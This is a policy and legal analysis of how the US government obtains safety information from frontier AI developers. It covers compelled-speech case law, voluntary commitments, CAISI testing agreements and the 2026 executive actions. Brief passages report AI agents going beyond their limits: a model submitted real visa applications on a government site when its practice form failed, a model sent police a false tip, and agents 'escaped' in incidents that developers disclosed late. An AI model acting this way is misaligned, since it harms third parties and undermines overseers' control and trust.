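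In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied strict scrutiny to reports that companies had to send to an official. California had required large social media companies to tell its attorney general twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other categories, and what they did about such posts. Errors and omissions could cost up to $15,000 per violation per day. The court found that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies reveal their views on politically charged subjects. It did not decide whether the state could require companies to submit their existing terms of service. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce the contested provisions.

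A company can report the number of operations used in training, hand over test results, or say when an incident began without expressing such a view. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting mostly this kind of information. It also proposed asking about activities or risks that "raise national security concerns," which would have been harder to defend because the company would have had to judge which ones did.

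### Confidential facts and the case against them

Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, gives the fullest argument for treating reports to an agency more leniently than public statements. Oregon requires drugmakers to explain certain price increases of 10% or more to a state agency. The agency posts most of the information online, but it may publish trade secrets only if the public interest requires it. According to the drugmakers, companies had made more than 10,500 trade-secret claims by December 2023. The agency had not published any of the information those claims covered.

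Writing for a divided Ninth Circuit panel, Koh listed reports that governments already collect, such as executives' pay and injuries from medical devices. Two other appeals courts had refused to treat reporting duties as compelled speech merely because they required specific information. One case concerned a tax form for large cash payments and the other investment managers' reports of their holdings. Koh also relied on a 1988 Supreme Court decision about professional fundraisers. North Carolina could not make them tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity, but it could collect their financial reports and publish the figures itself.

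On this reasoning, a developer that sends test results to an agency does not have to recite a government message to its customers. If the agency keeps the results private, nobody else will mistake them for the developer's public position.

But the same court, the Ninth Circuit, had kept a California reporting requirement blocked a year earlier in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024). The law required online businesses to write reports on whether their products could expose children to harmful content, among other risks, and to plan how to reduce those risks before children used the product. The state pointed out that the reports stayed confidential, but the court said California had cited no authority for why this would make the First Amendment inapplicable. The court found that the requirement compelled businesses to "opine on potential harm to children" and applied strict scrutiny.

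This is a serious problem for AI mandates because many of them require developers to assess risk. *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would help invalidate risk-assessment laws for both AI and the internet.

Confidentiality can even weaken the government's case. Commercial speech gets less protection than other speech, but courts developed the category for advertising, and a private report to an agency is not an advertisement. If every compelled report gets strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech, a confidential report could be harder to defend than a product label. Koh called such results counterintuitive but did not rule them out, because Oregon's law survived intermediate scrutiny as a regulation of commercial speech. That classification relied on the drugs being on sale. A report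 about a model that a developer uses only in-house, and may never sell, would fit the category less well.

The best reply is that the outcome in *NetChoice* depended on what businesses had to say. They could not describe the risk to children without deciding which content was harmful, which is a contested moral and political judgment. A developer that reports whether its model completed a simulated cyberattack is describing how its product performs. Koh read both *NetChoice* and *X Corp.* this way, and noted that the *NetChoice* panel had objected to businesses having to go beyond opinions about their own products.

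Confidential factual reports are legally safer, but mainly because they are factual. Confidentiality matters more for trade secret claims than for speech claims, at least in the Ninth Circuit. An assessment of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon falls somewhere between fact and opinion. It requires judgment, but the judgment is technical and concerns the company's own product. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by asking for the test method, the raw results and the developer's existing written conclusion, rather than ordering the developer to form a new opinion in the state's terms.

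Even under strict scrutiny, the government would have arguments that California lacked in the children's case. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest, and a private report burdens speech less than a compulsory public warning. But officials would have to show that they need the reports. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a case about freedom of association, the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state the names of their major donors. The state had hardly used the lists in its investigations, and it had leaked some of them despite promising confidentiality.

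If officials could also use a report to stop a model's release, developers could separately argue under the First Amendment that the government was restraining speech in advance. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that courts would probably allow a government approval system for AI models, but that Congress would have to create it by law.

### Where the lawsuits stand

The main legal challenge to an AI disclosure law concerns disclosure to the public. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the first deadline, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, xAI asked the federal district court to block enforcement while the case continued.

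In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI had the right to sue because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. But its trade-secret claim was too abstract to succeed at this stage.

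California's law survived for the moment, even though the judge applied intermediate scrutiny, a stricter test than the state's supporters wanted. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes the judge's explanation that the Supreme Court had made only limited use of the more lenient *Zauderer* test outside misleading advertising.

On appeal, xAI argues that the summaries are not commercial speech because they don't propose a sale and the company has no economic reason to publish them. It also argues that the Oregon case is different because it involved reports to a government agency. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting California, compares the summaries to ingredient lists and replies that companies rarely have an economic reason to publish warnings about their own products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) also argues that courts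 should apply relaxed review to laws that help accurate product information reach the public.

The trade-secret argument has some force if a summary would reveal an unusual source that rivals could copy. But the statute requires a general description, and xAI writes it, so the company can limit what it reveals. Its speech argument looks weaker than X's did, because saying where data came from does not require a political judgment. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse the ruling, and that the court had published no decision by November 28. AB 2013 therefore remains enforceable against xAI. The children's risk reports are still blocked, as the Ninth Circuit confirmed in a later opinion.

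A ruling for xAI could affect more than public summaries. If the court held that facts about a product on the market are not commercial speech when a company is forced to publish them, confidential reports to an agency would be even harder to classify as commercial speech. A ruling for California would give states stronger support for requiring companies to disclose facts, but it may offer little guidance on confidential reports or assessments of catastrophic risk.

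The Oregon case could matter more, because the drugmakers have asked the Supreme Court to hear it. PhRMA (2026), their trade association, objects that the Ninth Circuit let the state justify the law merely by saying that buyers know less than sellers. xAI argues in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. On June 22, 2026, the justices asked the federal government for its views (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

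Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, cites an estimate that the Supreme Court eventually hears 70–75% of the cases in which it asks for the Solicitor General's views. Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, which opposes the Oregon law, argues that legislators like disclosure rules because companies bear the cost. This is a fair objection to requiring reports that nobody reads, but it does not show that such requirements are unconstitutional.

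The Supreme Court could strike down only Oregon's requirement that companies explain their prices, leaving ordinary factual reporting requirements in place. Judge Bea took roughly this position in his Ninth Circuit dissent, accepting the duties to report prices and sales revenue. If the justices instead applied strict scrutiny in general to reports that companies must file with agencies, the government would need evidence that each question in an AI reporting mandate served a compelling purpose. Many existing reporting requirements in other industries would face the same test.

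## What have developers disclosed when they were only asked?

Requests avoid most of these constitutional disputes because they don't compel developers to disclose anything. White House officials began making them in 2023, a few months before Biden ordered companies to report, and federal officials have continued since Trump revoked the order. Several leading developers have let the government test their models before release. There is much less public evidence about their other promises, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company kept them.

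### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

Two of the commitments concern safety before release. Companies promised to red-team their models for risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, using both staff and outsiders, and to work toward sharing information about dangers with governments and one another. Two more concern security, with companies promising to protect unreleased model weights and to reward outsiders who find and report flaws. Under the other four, companies would help people recognize AI-generated audio and images, research risks to society, apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer, and publish reports on their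 models' capabilities and safety. The commitment to publish reports was the only one that promised disclosure to the public.

The White House changed the scope of the commitments between the first two rounds. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those already released. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, so a company's next flagship model was covered even if rivals had already released better ones.

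Companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a state law such as California's would count. Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the federal mandate but did not cancel the commitments, which nominally remain in effect. But the White House never set up a way to monitor whether companies kept them.

### Testing agreements

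On August 29, 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a new body inside the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. FedScoop noted that the agreements went further than the 2023 commitments because they let the government review the models themselves. They were still voluntary, and Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described them as not legally binding.

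The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI and kept the program. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, a spokesperson said the deals with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration had renegotiated them to reflect its own AI plan and the commerce secretary's instructions to CAISI.

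Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from short announcements. NIST announced that the 2026 agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. They also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use secret information about weapons or enemy hackers. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The announcement describes any resulting changes to products as voluntary. It mentions no minimum testing period and no power to delay a release, so a developer apparently decides for itself how to respond if CAISI finds a problem.

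CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, which is good evidence that developers were cooperating, but the public can't tell from that number how many models CAISI tested, what it found, or whether any developer changed a product as a result. Within a week, the Commerce Department had even removed its own announcement of the three new agreements from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The link first led to an error page and later to CAISI's site.

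The June 2026 executive order on early access to models set up another voluntary process. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show the testing framework only to companies that might take part.

CAISI's place in the government has also become less clear. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. The story used a newer name for the center, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A developer might be less comfortable showing a dangerous result to government scientists if it expects political staff to hear about it.

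### Requests for comment

Public requests for comment are open to anyone and mostly draw advice. In early 2025 the White House requested ideas for its AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000 comments. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic replied, largely to explain which policies they wanted.

Agencies use developers' comments to write guidance, standards and rules. An agency writing a binding rule must consider and respond to significant comments. It doesn't have to when it is only gathering information, as CAISI was when it published its questions about AI agents in January 2026. Even in a public reply, a developer can describe a defense that works, and an agency can turn several such descriptions into guidance for the whole industry. These descriptions are useful, but officials learn little from them about any particular model.

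### The September 2026 accord

The newest set of promises is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* names the executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta).

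Each company made four commitments. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and after deployment. These controls will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent board committee will oversee this work and receive reports from the internal team and the auditor.

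As press reports describe them, none of these four commitments involves sending information to the government. The audit reports go to the company's board, and the company chooses and presumably pays the auditor. The audits could still make models safer, since a director who reads a worrying one can demand changes. But officials would learn about an audit only if the company told them or they used another power to ask for it.

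Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had made the 2023 commitments. Several companies have accepted one kind of request but not another.

| Company | 2023 commitments | Testing agreement announced by May 2026 | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
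| Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

The accord has no penalties, and it had no deadlines when the companies signed it. The deadlines came on December 3, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), the White House task force on AI announced in autumn 2026. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that companies "will aim" to convene the board committee by the January date. The statement lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

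These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. On January 1, a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name. It will be harder to tell whether the audits are any good, and that may take a long time because, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are supposed to monitor.

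People's views of the accord mostly match their views of regulation. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it a positive step in many ways but said it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Zuckerberg called it a start. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center as saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the risks.

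### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

The accord's first deadlines have not passed, so the best evidence on compliance is about the older promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues scored all 16 signers on what they had made public by December 31, 2024.

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company earned a point if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed many disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

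The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect the gap arose because the commitments fitted the first group's business better.

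These totals are a poor measure of what governments learned, because every indicator counts equally. All 16 companies earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps market those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, both through their 2024 testing agreements. Every signer belonged to a consortium run by the AI Safety Institute, but Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used it to give officials non-public information. The researchers also gave no credit for congressional testimony, sales to agencies or answers to investigators. Nine companies earned the point for sharing information with other companies, so the public evidence suggests that developers were more willing to share information with competitors than with the government.

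Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment and the results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the other results. The 16 companies could each earn one point on each of three indicators, for a total of 48. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had the highest scores, with two points each. Amazon and Google earned one each, and the other eleven companies earned none. That makes 8 points out of 48, or 17%.

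### What public evidence can show

A low score means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could score low and still have kept its promise. A developer might protect its weights very well and sensibly publish nothing about it, or it might have briefed officials confidentially. The study therefore doesn't show that 14 of the 16 companies told the government nothing.

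High scores need to be read just as carefully, because a point means that a company described doing something, and the researchers could not check whether it did it well. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. Companies that make no audio or image models automatically satisfied the indicators about labeling AI-generated audio and images, which are worth up to four points, or 13% of the total.

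The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI would probably have red-teamed their models without a promise to the White House. Measuring the effect requires knowing what each company would have done otherwise, so the researchers recommend that companies report after six months on what they changed.

The study shows that outsiders could not confirm about half of what companies had promised, even though nearly all of the companies had made their promises at least 15 months earlier. That is a failing in a public commitment, even if some companies did more than they disclosed. Wang and colleagues argue that companies could reveal more without disadvantage to themselves. Even on weight security, at least one company met each indicator, so some disclosure is evidently compatible with good security.

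When *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers about their progress after a year, six replied. It found signs of progress on red-teaming and on marking AI-generated content, but less on sharing information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular scorecard that inspired the White House study's method, rates developers on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score was about 40 out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. That edition used different indicators and covered different companies, so the drop in the average doesn't prove that any particular developer became more secretive. The index also measures openness to the public, so a company could score badly while telling the government a great deal.

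### The case for asking

Officials can make voluntary requests without waiting for Congress. The first companies made their commitments three months before Biden signed his executive order, and six companies accepted the 2026 accord while Trump still opposed federal legislation.

Asking for information is faster than passing a new statute, but an order based on an existing statute can be faster still. BIS sent its compulsory survey less than three months after Biden's order. The first public evidence that a signer was giving the government non-public access came 13 months after the July 2023 commitments, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed their testing agreements.

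A better argument for voluntary requests is that they have lasted. Trump ended Biden's mandate on his first day back in office, but the voluntary testing program survived the change of president and grew from two companies to five. Voluntary arrangements gave the new administration less to object to, and it could change the terms without writing a new rule. A future administration or any of the developers could end them just as quickly, since no law keeps them in place.

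Requests can also be more flexible. Companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment, aim for more than legal compliance, and use the same approach in several countries. Unlike Biden's mandate, CAISI's agreements let officials run their own tests on a model with its safeguards removed. Congress could require such access, but a statute would have to define adequate access in advance, and testing methods change every few months.

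This flexibility has drawbacks. The 2023 commitments were flexible largely because they were vague. The public also had no chance to comment when the administration renegotiated the testing agreements, although it did when BIS proposed its reporting rule.

Supporters of voluntary reporting also expect developers to be more candid if they don't fear punishment. Aviation has long relied on a version of this idea by protecting people who voluntarily report safety problems. Developers give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, which suggests that some of them trust it. But candor depends on what officials may do with the information, and a request does not determine that. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements mentions no restriction on how officials may use what they receive. Congress could protect mandatory reports just as well as voluntary ones, so the hope for more candor is mainly a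 reason to restrict how officials use information, and only partly a reason to make reporting voluntary.

Trump gave a different reason for relying on what he called "tremendous self-policing" by developers, saying that models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. That claim is hard to accept because CAISI staff have evaluated advanced models with the developers' help, including some that had not been released.

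### The case against relying on requests

Developers that can choose what to disclose tend to disclose what makes them look good. The White House study fits this pattern. Every company described its models' capabilities, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments. Senator Hawley made a similar complaint in 2026 about redactions in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI outputs in high-stakes settings on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence should be available. The warning applies equally to what developers say about their systems.

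Defenders of voluntary requests reply that mandates also produce selective answers. A company that must report its test results can run fewer tests, or describe them in the narrowest terms the law allows. Letting officials test the model does more to solve this problem than requiring another document, and developers have so far allowed it voluntarily. This reply is strong for capabilities that CAISI can test, but weak for incidents and internal use, where officials have to rely on what the company tells them.

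The government has no remedy if a company says nothing. If one of the six signers has no auditor on January 1, the accord gives the White House nothing to enforce. Bad publicity might be enough to make companies comply, especially those that sell to cautious businesses. The FTC could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but not against one that missed the deadline and kept quiet, because such a case needs a specific false statement. The SI Force has tried to get around this problem with stern language. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

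Some companies never agree to take part. Careless developers have the least reason to volunteer because they have the most to hide, so a voluntary system may be least informative about the companies that worry officials most. Holdouts may change their minds, as xAI, which was not among the 2023 signers, accepted both a testing agreement and the accord in 2026. Officials can also test some models without the developer's consent. CAISI has evaluated models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download. This is possible only after a model's release, and not for models that a company keeps to itself.

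In June 2026, the White House publicly pressed Meta to submit its models for review, as OpenAI and Google had done (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*). Such pressure may bring in companies that would otherwise stay out, but their cooperation becomes less voluntary as the pressure becomes more effective.

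## When does a voluntary request become compulsory in practice?

A developer may lawfully refuse a request, but it will hesitate if it expects officials to punish the refusal in some other way. Officials don't have to state the threat, and they can carry it out under a different law from the one they used to make the request. In June 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary system for testing models before release. Ten days later it used export controls to restrict two models already on the market. In October it told all AI companies that reporting incidents was "not optional". Critics call the result de facto licensing.

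### The June 2 order

Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had compared the system they were planning to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. In May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said it was "really quite likely" that testing would extend to all AI companies, although Insurance Journal (2026) reported that it was unclear whether testing would be mandatory. That month, President Trump shelved a draft order that reportedly gave officials up to 90 days with each model. The version he signed on June 2, Executive Order 14409, allows 30 days.

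Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" but did not define the category. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives August 1 as the deadline for the framework. A developer would first work with the government to find out whether a model it was still building was covered. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), describes classified benchmarks that the National Security Agency (NSA) administers. Because the tests are secret, a company has to ask whether its model is covered, whereas under Biden's order it could tell from its own computing figures whether it had to report.

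If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes this as a narrower release in place of an immediate public one. The order sets no date for public release, so the public could wait longer than 30 days.

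Access is subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections, and to "use, and nondisclosure requirements". That wording allows a use restriction, but the order doesn't define it, so developers had to wait for the details in the framework.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't cite that section as authority for a licensing system, but the clause doesn't stop them from using another law against a particular model.

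### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, the administration used another law to direct Anthropic to let only US citizens use Mythos 5, its most powerful model, and Fable 5, the version open to the public. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the directive would have barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from using them. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check every user's citizenship. It then sent senior technical staff to Washington to meet officials, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026).

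The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

Accounts of the cause differ. Albergotti's source said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had also reported a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic at first refused to act on the report and denied that the issue was real, but a source close to the company disputed that Anthropic had refused to resolve the problem. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which reports both accounts, attributes the breakdown largely to clashing personalities.

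Whichever version is right, officials acted on a tip from another company and on their own suspicions. They don't seem to have relied on the voluntary framework, which did not exist yet. A developer that withheld its test results from the government would have been just as exposed.

The directive was a binding order, so Anthropic could not simply decline. Willfully violating export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. It is less clear whether the directive was lawful. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). But chatbot users receive answers, not the model's weights, and most of those answers don't exist until the user asks for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that merely being able to access technology is not a release. Officials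 could in principle have added the models to the list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule whose entry would have covered model weights.

Anthropic therefore had a respectable legal argument, but it complied and negotiated.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two weeks after the directive, on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of federally vetted organizations. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, reports that the company limited the release under pressure from the administration. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published a legal order requiring the limit, and Lawfare describes it as a government request.

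The arrangement closely resembled the trusted-partner stage in the June 2 order. But agencies still had five weeks to finish the framework, so OpenAI was following part of a voluntary procedure that officials had not yet written.

The Trump administration reportedly finished its AI testing framework in early August and declined to publish it. Companies had seen a draft and sent back changes. By September, the people involved were essentially relying on memory for its contents, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Sources also said the framework had no process for companies to publicly report harm that a model causes before its release, such as the harm at Hugging Face in July. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was still withholding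 the details.

Officials have good reason to classify the tests, because publishing a benchmark that measures whether a model can attack a particular military system would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But officials could explain the procedure without revealing any test questions: who decides that a model is covered, how long the partner stage may last, and how a developer can object. Journalists and members of Congress currently can't tell whether the framework restricts how officials use test results, or whether a developer that declined would face any consequences. De Mooy (2026) was already objecting to the secrecy in early August in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

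### The October 9 statement

The SI Force took its first action in response to a voluntary report. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

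Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. It told the State Department about the visa applications on October 8, notified the SI Force on October 9, and published a report that evening. The task force's leaders issued a statement the same day. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement.

In the statement, officials said they expected Anthropic to provide "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public" and immediate help for anyone the incidents had harmed. They also said that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and put safeguards in place. They called notification and remediation "a critical national security obligation" and warned that they would not tolerate delay.

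Administration officials described this as a mandate, but it fails all three tests of one.

The first test is where the duty comes from. The officials cited no statute, regulation or executive order requiring companies to report. They mentioned the memorandum that President Trump had "secured" from leading developers, evidently the September accord. But none of the accord's reported commitments involves telling the government about incidents, and a promise by six companies can't bind the rest of the industry.

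A mandate also carries a penalty for refusing, and Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left unclear what the penalties would be and how officials would enforce it. A company might still be prosecuted if its model broke into a computer, since the June order told the Attorney General to prioritize such crimes. But the prosecution would be for the intrusion, not for failing to report it, and fear of prosecution could even discourage a company from reporting.

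The officials did not promise to keep the information confidential, and they demanded its disclosure to the public. A developer that reported an incident under this statement would therefore lack the assurance of privacy that best protects business information from public-records requests.

The officials also left out details a company would need to comply. They did not define an incident, name an office to receive reports or set a deadline more precise than "immediately". A model that tries to open a blocked web page during a test has arguably acted outside its limits. If that counts as an incident, a large developer could have thousands to report.

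The statement was therefore a request for information worded as an order. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, could have made the request at least partly binding by issuing an order. The Commerce Department could have done so through a survey under the Defense Production Act. Neither agency appears to have used its power for this purpose. State law may separately require a company to report the same incident.

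### From a warning to a safe harbor

In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) called the statement a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. Officials' actions since then have been much milder.

On October 15 the SI Force held its first formal meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to Stan, the White House said the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

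Officials began designing the notification process six days after they had declared notification compulsory. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training of advanced models.

By November 12, Michael was describing progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents. Constantin (2026) noted in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that OpenAI and other developers had often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. The task force also discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, officials advised agencies to limit companies'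 liability for 12 months because existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information.

The administration put this approach in writing in a December 7 memo, which directs agencies to spend the next 12 months encouraging companies to share information about cyber threats, including incidents they are not legally required to disclose. According to *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026), agencies are to propose ways to shield companies from liability for what they report, but companies must still fix the flaws.

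The memo covers American companies in general, so it doesn't formally withdraw the October statement. But offering AI developers a safe harbor for voluntary reports would make little sense if the administration believed it had already made those reports compulsory. The memo also comes closer to a use restriction than anything in the October statement, since a safe harbor would limit how agencies could use a report against the company that filed it. Agencies have yet to write the safe harbor's terms.

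### Is this de facto licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The center is a left-leaning think tank, but people who usually oppose regulation have similar worries. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warned that a regulatory "choke point" would inevitably become a tool of political power for a later administration. It cited an alternative from Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, in which developers would agree to give CAISI access to models with significant new capabilities a few weeks before public release. Officials would respond to any threats through existing channels, with no new legal powers.

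As written, that proposal looks much like the June 2 order, since both involve a few weeks of voluntary access. The difference is what a developer expects to happen if it refuses.

Before June 12, a developer that declined a request could expect some bad publicity. Afterwards, it knew that officials could remove a model from the market in a day, under a law not designed for AI, without publishing their reasons. A developer that has spent heavily on a model would be foolish to release it without finding out whether officials object. If they do, it has a strong incentive to do what they ask. Because the framework is secret, the developer also can't show that it has met a published standard. A voluntary system could therefore work like a licensing system.

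Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the Anthropic directive the worst version of licensing, because officials had acted arbitrarily and only after release. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, suggested that the episode might preview how the administration's oversight would work. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

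The events of 2026 don't all support the argument equally.

| Government action | What officials wanted | Could the developer lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access under the June 2 order | To test models before release | Yes |
| June 12 directive to Anthropic | To limit who could use two models | No, unless a court set it aside |
| June request to OpenAI | A limited first release | Apparently yes |
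| October 9 statement | Incident reports and repairs | Apparently yes, under federal law |

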